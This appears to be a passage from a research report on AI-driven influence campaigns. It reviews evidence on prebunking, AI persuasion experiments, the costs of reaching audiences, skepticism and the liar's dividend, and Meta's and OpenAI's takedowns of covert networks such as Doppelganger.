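The 2020 data are limited, however, to 96 Bad News players and three true items. The estimated gain in discernment was d = 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.29), so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants and found an average gain of 0.20. Belief in true information also rose by 0.20, whereas spreading doubt would have lowered it.

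In a separate article, Higham objects to the common practice of calculating discernment by subtracting the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. That gap can widen because people have started using the rating scale differently, even if they are no better at telling true items from false ones.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, answered the critics with a signal detection analysis of their own, covering 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment, and neither made people more skeptical or more credulous overall. Stafford calls this a clear signal but not a decisive one, because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as test headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of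 manipulation, adding more experiments like them would not correct it. He also cites an independent team whose data showed more skepticism and no better discernment.

The effect on discernment may also vary from one prebunk to the next. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three videos on 1,583 people in *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025). All three helped viewers detect manipulative posts, but only the one about polarization made them better at telling manipulative posts from harmless ones. Another of the group's videos, about moving the goalposts, appeared to raise distrust of relevant content in general. A small average gain in discernment still seems more likely than none, since the larger dataset shows one under the kind of analysis the critics prefer. But a defender would want to test each video before showing it to millions of people.

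### Field tests on three platforms

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, developed five short videos about manipulation techniques. They ran prebunking videos as YouTube ads aimed at people who followed American political news, and within 24 hours quizzed viewers and a control group on the technique shown. Viewers were about 5 to 10% better at recognizing it than the control group. Google has since shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

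van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, ran a similar test on Instagram, where people scroll past much of what they see. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second video to 375,597 people in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. It warned of emotional manipulation and used a fake headline linking yoga to cancer as its weakened dose. About 12% of the people it reached, or 45,285, watched at least half of it.

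One to ten days later, the researchers showed these viewers a headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. They asked the same question of a control group who hadn't watched the video. Instagram doesn't let advertisers randomize, so the researchers used birth months as the closest substitute, and everyone in the control group was born in April, July or October. Each group gave 403 answers. Of the viewers, 60% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38% of the controls. In a new poll five months later, with fewer answers from viewers, the figures were 66% and 44%.

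The 21-point gap probably overstates the video's effect. The viewers had chosen to watch a video about manipulation, while the control group included people who would have skipped it, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the first poll answered it. The poll also contained one manipulative headline and no honest one, so its results can't show whether viewers had become better at recognizing fearmongering or had started to see it everywhere.

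The video campaign was cheap, though, costing about $7,300 at $8.25 per thousand showings. If the gap is taken at face value, it cost about 76 cents for each additional person who could answer the question.

To lower R, the average number of new spreaders that each spreader creates, prebunking has to make people share less manipulative content as well as recognize the techniques behind it. Lu and colleagues found an average drop in people's stated willingness to share misinformation (d = −0.35), but the studies varied so much that the true effect could be zero. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, looked at real posts. They listed 967,640 Twitter accounts that followed people whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation, and ran ads with either a 30-second prebunking video or an unrelated one about children's learning.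 They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In their first study, 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to unreliable sites.

This doesn't show that the video failed. Twitter's ad system matched the list so loosely that only about 7.5% of the accounts on it could have seen the videos, and the researchers didn't know which ones. If the prebunking video had cut the sharing of unreliable links by a third among the people who saw it, the figure for the whole group would have dropped only from 0.47% to 0.46%.

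Roozenbeek and colleagues also give a reason to expect small effects even in a perfect test. Many people who share misinformation do so out of partisanship or habit, and learning to recognize it wouldn't stop them. A video can change only what the others share, and only if they watch it, learn from it and then see something misleading before they forget the lesson. The researchers cite one quiz about spotting online trolls that had a sizable effect, but its players retweeted less of everything for a week.

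### Forgetting and boosters

Maertens and colleagues measured three kinds of inoculation over about a month and gave some participants a booster after eight or nine days. Their effect sizes (d) were:

| Format | Right away | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text on the climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant | not significant |
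| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The rows measure different things, so the larger starting figures for the text and the game don't show that they work better than the video. The video's figure measures how well people distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones, while the game's figure covers only how people rated misleading posts and so could reflect a general increase in doubt.

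The best booster for the video was a reminder of how to spot emotional language. After 29 days, the effect was 0.25 with a second viewing of the original video, 0.26 with a video that only repeated the threat, and 0.23 with no booster. In all three formats, memory of the lesson predicted resistance better than motivation did. People therefore seem to lose their protection mainly because they forget the lesson, and repeating the threat does little to restore it.

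The text results suggest that forgetting is fast at first and then slows. The effect roughly halved in eight days. At that pace, only about 9% would have been left after 29 days, but 38% was. Simple epidemic models that assume a constant rate of forgetting may therefore underestimate how long the remaining protection lasts. The 29-day estimate is uncertain, however. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* reports that up to 60% of participants in one of the five experiments had dropped out by day 30, and the people who return for a third session may be the ones who remember best.

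Estimates of how long the effects of videos last vary especially widely. The Twitter study by Roozenbeek and colleagues cites a test in which the effect of the emotional-language video faded within 48 hours. In their last experiment, Maertens and colleagues found that 78% of the effect remained after 29 days, although they write in their discussion that the effects of videos lose significance within two weeks. The Instagram polls showed no fading over five months. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single simple technique may be easier to remember, but any preexisting difference between viewers and controls would also persist over that period.

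### Training people against an AI persuader

These trials used manipulative posts and headlines, which don't respond to the reader. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to resist a chatbot. About half of the 274 American participants watched a video on the history of AI. The others spent about 15 minutes on LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates example answers, and picks the response that a reward system rates highest. Part of the game is close to a weakened dose of manipulation, since players produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details.

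Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels while favoring certain ones. Across all three, the odds that a chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had played LLMimic (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%).

In the control group, 32% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. If the 42% reduction in odds applies there, the tutorial would lower this to about 22%. That would be a worthwhile benefit for any one person, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who can make many attempts. If the chatbot approached ten people and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would pay is 98% without the tutorial and 91% with it.

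The tutorial also made the charity's chatbot less successful, so at least part of the effect was general resistance. The amounts given were slight evidence of discernment. Among the people who agreed to pay, LLMimic players gave more than the control group to the charity ($72 against $62) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But participants knew they weren't spending real money, and Fan and colleagues didn't test them again later. A 15-minute tutorial is also hard to deliver to a whole population, though an employer or government office could require it of staff who are likely targets.

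### One quiz versus months of persuasion

Most of these trials measure whether people recognize a manipulation technique or rate a post as unreliable, usually soon after the lesson. Recognizing manipulation is a different skill from judging truth. A 2024 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, cited by van der Linden and colleagues, found that inoculation helped people judge accuracy only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy.

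The people running a real campaign can repeat their messages for months, reply to objections and drop any technique that a popular video has taught people to notice. If a video about emotional language reached most voters, for example, a sensible operator would write calmer posts. The test posts in these experiments don't adapt, so the measured effects may overstate how well prebunking protects people against a long campaign whose operators change their methods.

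None of the trials varies how many campaigns people face, either. They estimate a warning's effect at one level of manipulation, so they can't show whether, or how fast, p falls as the number of campaigns grows. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* addresses volume, but it covers nudges, which prompt people to take more care without teaching them a technique. It reports a small, immediate improvement in sharing even where misinformation is scarce. To measure β, the rate at which success per campaign falls with the number of campaigns, researchers could randomly assign people to feeds with one, ten or a hundred campaigns for several weeks and count how many people each campaign persuades.

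### How much of a population one video protects

Three numbers give a rough estimate of the share of people that a prebunking campaign protects: the share who watch it, the share of viewers who gain the skill, and the share of that effect left some months later. For the Instagram video after five months, the result is

12% × 21.4% × 100% ≈ 2.6%

of the people the ad reached. The last factor is optimistic. If the effect instead faded by 22% every 29 days, the rate that Maertens and colleagues found over the first month, 28% of it would be left after five months.

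The epidemic threshold shows which messages that much protection could stop:

| Assumptions | Share protected after five months | Stops messages with R below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% watch, no fading | 2.6% | 1.03 |
| 12% watch, 22% fades every 29 days | 0.7% | 1.01 |
| Everyone watches, no fading | 21.4% | 1.27 |

A message with an R of 1.5 would spread in all three cases, even though these figures treat everyone who learned to name the technique as completely resistant. The protection also barely changes the chance that at least one campaign in a flood succeeds. If protecting 2.6% of people lowers each campaign's chance of success by 2.6%, an attacker running 5,000 campaigns, each with an initial 0.1% chance, would see the chance of at least one success fall from 99.3% to 99.2%.

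Defenders could run the ad repeatedly. At Instagram's price and the same number of showings per person, reaching a country of 50 million people once would cost about $1 million. To stop a message with an R of 3, defenders would need to keep two thirds of the population protected. If people forget at the 22% rate and each run protects another 2.6% of the unprotected, that would take about 19 runs a month. Many governments could afford this, but people who skipped the ad the first time would probably keep skipping it.

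## Experiments on skepticism, repetition and competing messages

Prebunking only works on people who read or watch it, and many scroll past. People who encounter manipulation every day might learn to recognize it without prebunking, because they see so many examples. If they do, each campaign makes it harder for the next to succeed, and p falls as n grows.

### Disliking a persuader and resisting one

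Consumer researchers have studied this kind of learning for decades. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) described how people form beliefs about what persuaders want and how they try to get it, then use those beliefs to cope with the next attempt. A shopper who has learned that salespeople flatter customers may discount a compliment and think less of the salesperson. Isaac and Calder (2025) write in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the model has since grown in importance.

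A flood can weaken campaigns in this way only if people recognize the later messages as persuasion and that recognition makes them harder to persuade, not just more irritated.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. The researchers described the campaign as wanting either to inform or to persuade, and the conversation as being with either a human or a chatbot. People judged openly persuasive outreach less acceptable, more threatening to their freedom to hold their own opinions, and worse for their trust in the organization behind it. Using a chatbot instead of a human had a similar effect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the reaction against persuasion to *reactance*, the urge to restore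 a freedom that seems threatened, and cite older research in which warning people about persuasive intent made them harder to persuade.

However, nobody in this experiment talked to a campaigner or a chatbot. Willingness to take part was the only outcome without a consistent penalty, and it matters most for whether people listen to a campaign.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people resist a message more when told that AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies that few people hold strong views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages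 raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label changed that effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

Even at the low end of that interval, the label would reduce the message's effect by only about 18%. An attacker with 5,000 campaigns could withstand a much larger fall in p.

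In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on immigration policy in which a chatbot that admitted to being an AI changed opinions as much as one that claimed to be human, both immediately and five weeks later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive people find a message rarely correlates with how much it changes their opinions.

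People seem to dislike AI persuaders without resisting them much. That might change if they come to associate AI writing with manipulation. Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't tell readers its purpose, and they may even have taken "expert AI model" as a recommendation. A label saying that a foreign government paid for the message could work much better, but someone would first have to discover the funding.

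### How far an AI can move people

Many of the labeling studies used a single written message. A chatbot can also answer objections, and newer models do this very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, then rated it again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to, and didn't ask them to guess.

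The effects below are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat about something other than politics:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

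The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. During the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people Hackenburg and colleagues assessed individually in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

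More claims brought diminishing returns, though. The slower AI moved people by roughly 10 points with 12 claims, and the full-speed AI moved them by about 14 points with 37, so the effect per claim fell by about half as the number of claims tripled. Treating each claim as a small attempt gives a β of about 0.7, which means the total effect still rose with more claims. This is only a rough analogy to a flood of campaigns, because all the claims came from one persuader and supported one conclusion.

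Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a serious problem for the idea that a flood teaches people to resist, because they can't learn much from lies they never notice.

The effects shrank more with time than with suspicion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

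In their fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received another bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. This decay matters less to a campaign that needs someone to act only once, such as by revealing a password.

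### The price of a hearing

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to sit through these conversations, but a real campaign has to find its own listeners. Chen and colleagues estimated what that would cost. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher did equally well. They then tried out three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot:

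| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, plus a $1 payment to each participant | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The researchers estimated that persuading a voter with ordinary video ads costs $100, more than with the chatbot. This comparison assumes that chatbots would keep their full effect outside a survey and that ads would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

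These estimates rely on models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as campaign ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they changed attitudes more than standard campaign ads. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per persuaded voter. It would barely change the $3.68 cost per conversation, because only 5 cents of that went to running the AI and the rest went to getting someone to start the conversation.

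Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 held a conversation of at least two messages on their side. An attacker who wanted 5,000 campaigns to have 1,000 conversations each would need about $18 million at the price of the ads that offered no payment, so the flood would cost far more than the software.

The price of reaching a listener would probably also rise with the size of the flood. Chen and colleagues note that ads tend to become more expensive before a major election because more campaigns want them. If doubling the number of campaigns doubled that price, a campaign with a fixed budget would reach half as many people. This would give a β of 1 for exposure even if no one became more skeptical.

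Campaigns can also reach people without buying ads. Chen and colleagues studied only chatbots, and they say that other AI methods, such as flooding social media, may be cheaper. A campaign that uses a fake persona to join an existing discussion pays nothing per listener, although it still has to compete for attention.

### When doubt spreads to true reports

If a flood makes people warier, they may also start to doubt true information. The prebunking videos mostly seem to avoid this, but other common responses to misinformation don't. In 2022, researchers showed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong a pair of mock Facebook posts. Depending on the group, the posts fact-checked a claim, gave tips on judging news, or reported on misinformation as a social problem, and each kind came in two versions.

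In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false statements, and four of the six also lowered belief in true ones. In Poland, four versions lowered belief in true statements. Hong Kong showed no clear effects. In a follow-up survey of the Americans a week later, all the effects had disappeared, so one or two posts probably do little lasting harm, though a flood would supply such reminders constantly.

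Whether the added doubt does more good than harm depends on how much of what people see is false. The American fact-check that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 on a four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.11. If doubting something true is as bad as believing something false, the fact-check does more good than harm only when more than 23% of the statements people see are false. For news coverage that warned about misinformation without saying how rare it is, the reductions were 0.14 and 0.13, which raises that threshold to about 47%. Most people's news is far more accurate than that today. In a big enough flood, general skepticism could become sensible, though by then people would also be losing a lot of true information.

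Some manipulators benefit directly from public skepticism. A politician caught saying something offensive can claim that the report is fake, and this sounds more plausible when people know that fakes are common. This advantage is called the *liar's dividend*. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that tested for it with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving one of four former politicians. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation.

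Politicians gained support by falsely claiming that written reports about them were misinformation. Support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when the statement stressed how hard it is to know what's true, and by 0.21 when it blamed political opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants said they wouldn't support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34% for one who claimed misinformation. Opposition also softened slightly among people from the other party. When the evidence was on video, the claim made a clear difference in only one of four tests, but these experiments took place before ordinary people could easily make convincing fake videos.

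Schiff and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence about floods than they seem. In a separate experiment, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation worked nearly as well as claiming misinformation. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, so politicians may have benefited about as much from lying long before fake news became a concern. The researchers also didn't vary how much misinformation people had seen beforehand. They found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

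Still, the liar's dividend shows why a single value of p can be misleading. General skepticism hinders campaigns that try to make people believe something but helps those that try to make people dismiss something. In a flood, p might decrease for a campaign that spreads a false scandal and increase for one that denies a real scandal.

### Repetition and borrowed crowds

People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Psychologists have reproduced this *illusory truth effect* many times since the 1970s. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The second exposure generally adds more than later ones do, so the effect levels off. Critics of a campaign can contribute to the effect, since a news story that debunks a claim usually has to repeat it.

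A campaign can also benefit from seeming to have many independent supporters. Suppose someone gives a rumor a 10% chance of being true and reasonably multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each independent person who vouches for it. One person would raise the probability to 14%, five to 46%, and ten to 87%. If one operator runs all ten accounts and they all repeat the same story, the correct figure is still 14%. Operators create fake personas largely so that readers will mistakenly count them as separate sources.

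Neither effect requires the reader to trust any one account much, and both can make p rise with volume. But they help only campaigns that push the same claim or closely related ones. A campaign to elect a mayor in Ohio gains no familiarity from 4,999 other campaigns about vaccines, tariffs or cryptocurrency.

### Opposing messages

Many campaigns face opposing messages. In influential 2007 experiments, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman had participants read arguments for and against a policy, varying how often each side appeared and how strong its arguments were, as rated by earlier participants. Strong arguments on opposite sides largely canceled each other out, leaving people near the position that their own values favored. A strong argument usually beat a weak one, even if the weak one appeared more often. Repeating a weak argument could even backfire, because people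 compared it with the better one.

That seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the number of claims matters so much, but the two results can both be right. Thirty-seven different claims aren't the same as one weak claim repeated 37 times, and Hackenburg's participants heard from one persuader at a time, with nobody to rebut the claims. The advantage of volume may therefore be smaller when people also hear from a competent opponent.

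When both sides use an AI to persuade voters, the overall effect depends on which voters talk to each AI. Suppose each conversation moves a person 12.9 points toward the side that starts it, and that opposing effects subtract. Two equally persuasive AIs then cancel out for everyone who talks to both. But if one side reaches 10% of voters and the other reaches 2%, the average voter moves about 1 point toward the first side. An equally persuasive AI would therefore be little use to an opponent who couldn't get people to talk to it.

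Timing can also decide which of two equally strong messages prevails. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, an effect of 13 points shrank to about 5 in a month. If the effects subtract, an equally strong reply that arrived a month after the first message would leave people about 8 points on the replier's side. Schiff and colleagues, whose participants saw the scandal and the rebuttal almost together, similarly note that in practice a later rebuttal might dominate because the first message has faded. Both sides therefore have a reason to save their biggest push for the last days before a vote, when fact-checkers have the least time to respond.

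Two rivals might pay for the same AI product and get different amounts of help with their arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for.

### One claim or thousands

These experiments imply that an attacker has a choice between two kinds of flood. If 5,000 campaigns push one claim, they can benefit from familiarity and apparent consensus, but they are then close to a single large attempt, which one strong rebuttal or one exposed network could defeat. Campaigns that push 5,000 unrelated claims are less likely to fail together, but they compete for listeners and don't make each other's claims familiar. So volume raises p under roughly the same conditions that make the formula for independent attempts wrong.

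The best evidence here that p falls as volume rises is that campaigns compete for scarce listeners and bid up the price of reaching them. The evidence that wariness protects people once they are listening is much weaker. AI labels barely reduce persuasion, and people in conversation rarely notice false claims. A strong opposing argument does seem to protect them, but a flood doesn't necessarily produce one, and the argument may not reach the people who heard the original message.

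None of these studies measured β either. To test for growing wariness, researchers could give one group a feed with few manipulative campaigns and another group a feed with many for several weeks, then show one new campaign to half of each group. The difference in opinion between the halves would be the new campaign's effect, and a smaller effect in the group with the crowded feed would suggest that wariness had grown.

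About 1,500 people divided among the test's four groups would be enough to detect a 10-point effect falling by half. This estimate uses the same assumptions as Gallegos and colleagues, who calculated that they needed about 500 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The test would have to start with more people, because some would drop out over several weeks.

Other groups could see earlier campaigns that supported the new campaign's claim, opposed it or were unrelated to it. Some participants should learn afterwards that the earlier messages were manipulative, since persuasion knowledge may depend on discovering the manipulation. The researchers would also need to let people scroll past the new campaign, and to include honest messages to distinguish discernment from general skepticism.

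Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data behind their results, which may already allow a first test without a new experiment. Many of their participants talked to several persuaders, each about a different issue, so someone could check whether a person's fifth persuader had less effect than the first. People who come back for a fifth conversation probably aren't typical, and five polite conversations are very different from a flood of manipulative campaigns. Still, a steep decline would be the first experimental sign that repeated persuasion makes people harder to persuade.

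## Platform enforcement and the record of exposed influence operations

Much of the defense against covert campaigns falls to investigators at technology companies, who can see evidence that readers can't, such as dozens of accounts with different names running on the same few devices. Their public reports are also the fullest record of how real campaigns fare, although they cover only detected campaigns.

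### How Meta removes a network

Meta prohibits coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), meaning networks run under false identities. It applies this rule to foreign and domestic operators alike, whatever their politics. In August 2026, it reported removing both Russian networks that attacked Ukraine's government and a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria that promoted support for Ukraine's military.

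Enforcement based only on content would miss many influence operations. Ben Nimmo, the investigator who designed the Breakout Scale, told reporters that these operations often promote accurate information in a deceptive way, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Shuts Down Influence Networks Using Its Tools in Russia, China* (2024). One network that Meta removed in 2026 advertised real Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential envoy while surveying Americans on whether they liked him. A filter for false claims would have let those articles through. Enforcement based on behavior also works when AI writes the posts, because better prose doesn't change who controls the accounts.

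Meta removes a network's accounts, Pages and ads together because operators prepare for losing some of them. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept reserve accounts so that its invented news brands could survive a partial removal. If Meta had deleted its accounts one by one, the operators could have worked out how each one was detected and carried on with the rest. After a removal, Meta watches for attempts by the same people to return.

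One discovery can also expose accounts on other platforms. Meta publishes lists of indicators, traces such as the web domains an operation used, so that other companies can search for them. Meta found one Russian network of 24 accounts and Pages only after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shared what it had learned from the operators' use of the chatbot. Such sharing raises q, the probability that one discovery ends many campaigns, because operators who use separate platforms no longer have independent chances of escaping detection.

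AI companies and social networks see different parts of an influence operation. An AI company may see a draft before anyone posts it, but the draft often looks innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be ordinary work or abuse depending on the context.

Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) has a large gap. If a real newspaper unknowingly prints an article by a fake columnist and shares it on its own Facebook page, Meta has no fake account to remove. The operations that spread furthest in 2026 used real institutions in this way.

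### Twelve networks, very different audiences

Since Meta began reporting on influence networks in 2017, it has disrupted hundreds of them, originating in 81 countries and targeting at least 135. Of these, 53 came from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France. These totals are a poor measure of effort, because a network of 10 accounts counts the same as one of more than 1,000.

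The August 2026 report gives audience sizes for twelve networks. The table adds the followers of each network's Facebook Pages and groups to those of its Instagram accounts, so it double-counts anyone who followed a network on both platforms.

| Origin | Main targets | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, for hire | France, UK, Australia, Iran, several African countries | 1,263 | 280,500 |
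| France and Spain, with Russian links | France and French-speaking Africa | 38 | 189,600 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 118 | 100,800 |
| Iran | United States | 35 | 79,400 |
| Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, Middle East, Africa | 41 | 64,600 |
| Russia (ANO Dialog) | Armenia and its diaspora | 51 | 20,000 |
| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa and others | 48 | 17,400 |
| Russia | Hungary | 10 | 15,200 |
| Russia (ANO Dialog) | Moldova, US, Ukraine, Africa | 144 | 8,900 |
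| Russia (Social Design Agency) | EU and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Europe and the US | 88 | 500 |
| Russia (Burke Institute) | Western countries, mainly France | 24 | 400 |

The Israeli network had more than a third of all the followers, and the six smallest networks together had less than 6%. The mean was about 65,000 followers per network, and the median was about 19,000. The models of limited attention produce this lopsided pattern, but twelve networks are too few to confirm them.

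Running more accounts didn't reliably bring a bigger audience. The Iranian network aimed at Americans had 79,400 followers with 35 accounts, many posing as activists and students who ran political meme pages. One of the Russian networks had four times as many accounts and about a ninth as many followers. Buying ads didn't reliably help either. The Burke Institute network's operators spent about $6,400 on ads, or $16 per follower, while the operators of the network aimed at Hungary spent about 9 cents per follower.

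Follower counts are only a rough measure of reach. Some followers may be fake, and a real person can follow a page without believing anything on it. The Israeli operators used automated accounts to comment on their main accounts' posts so that the posts would look popular and spread further.

Every CIB network Meta described used generative AI in some way, from profile pictures to fully automated production of posts. The least and most popular networks both used it, so using AI evidently doesn't guarantee an audience. Meta concludes that its behavioral methods still work against operations that use AI, because those methods found these networks. The methods can therefore catch such operations, but these cases don't show how many they miss.

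Meta also disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, created largely in Pakistan. It believes someone was stockpiling them for scammers, who could use accounts that already looked old. Meta removed them under its fraud rules rather than the CIB rule, so they aren't evidence of 575,000 attempts at political influence. But the case shows how a shared flaw can expose a large number of fake accounts. A program had apparently generated the account names without regard for how Hindi works, and some were unpronounceable. This helped Meta find the accounts even though they had posted little or nothing, though later suppliers will presumably generate more convincing names.

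### Doppelganger after four years of removals

Doppelganger is the most persistent Russian influence campaign that Meta tracks. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. The US Department of Justice also linked its early infrastructure to ANO Dialog, an organization that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. The campaign relies on counterfeit websites, which its operators keep replacing as defenders block them.

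By late 2024, its activity on Facebook had become very crude. The operators tried to run large numbers of ads, mostly images with a little text on top, aimed mainly at people in Germany, France and Israel. The ads didn't link to any website, and the accounts behind them didn't build an audience. Meta's automated systems usually blocked the ads before anyone saw them, so the method's success rate was close to zero even if a single view counted as success.

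The ads stopped suddenly in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same tactics, now targeting Hungary ahead of its election. They claimed that the opposition Tisza party would make shadowy deals with Brussels. Meta detected and removed this activity before the vote. In late May, the operators went back to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger had started several smaller campaigns that worked differently. The Social Design Agency set up what looked like local news brands for audiences in the EU and Ukraine, and attracted about 1,300 followers. ANO Dialog promoted the "Strong Armenia" party and a Russian-Armenian billionaire before Armenia's parliamentary elections in June. Its fake personas included Ani, a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan, and it used AI-generated photos and videos to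 match her story. The Armenian campaign had up to 20,000 followers.

Another ANO Dialog campaign combined propaganda with opinion polling. It asked people in Moldova and elsewhere emotionally loaded questions, sometimes in the name of a nonexistent research institute, then advertised the answers as if they were trustworthy statistics. The campaign had up to 8,900 followers.

The follower counts don't fit well with Meta's claim that constant pressure lowers the quality and reach of the operators' work by forcing them to keep changing. The blocked ads built no audience, while the smaller campaigns had up to about 30,000 followers combined. Enforcement seems to have pushed the operators from a method that had stopped working to others that worked a little better. It may still have helped, since a convincing persona takes more work than a two-line ad, and 30,000 followers is a small audience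 for several organizations with links to the Russian state.

Dividing the operation should also make its parts less likely to fail together, because software that detects the old ads won't necessarily detect Ani. But the separation was incomplete. Doppelganger and one of the ANO Dialog networks had hired the same contractor, and they used similar techniques to redirect people who clicked on their links. Investigators can use connections like these to trace one campaign to another.

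### From Category 1 to Category 5

Follower counts cover one company's platforms, so they miss material that spreads elsewhere. The Breakout Scale takes that wider spread into account, and OpenAI has applied it to the operations it finds among ChatGPT users:

| Category | Signs that investigators look for | OpenAI's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One platform, no spread beyond the operation's own accounts | Two China-linked clusters, June 2026 |
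| 2 | Several platforms without real spread, or real spread on one | Comments by Bogus Bylines, October 2026 |
| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to real audiences | Stop News, October 2024; Burke Institute, August 2026 |
| 4 | Pickup by mainstream media | Articles by Bogus Bylines, October 2026 |
| 5 | Comment or amplification by prominent people | Dark Clark, October 2026 |
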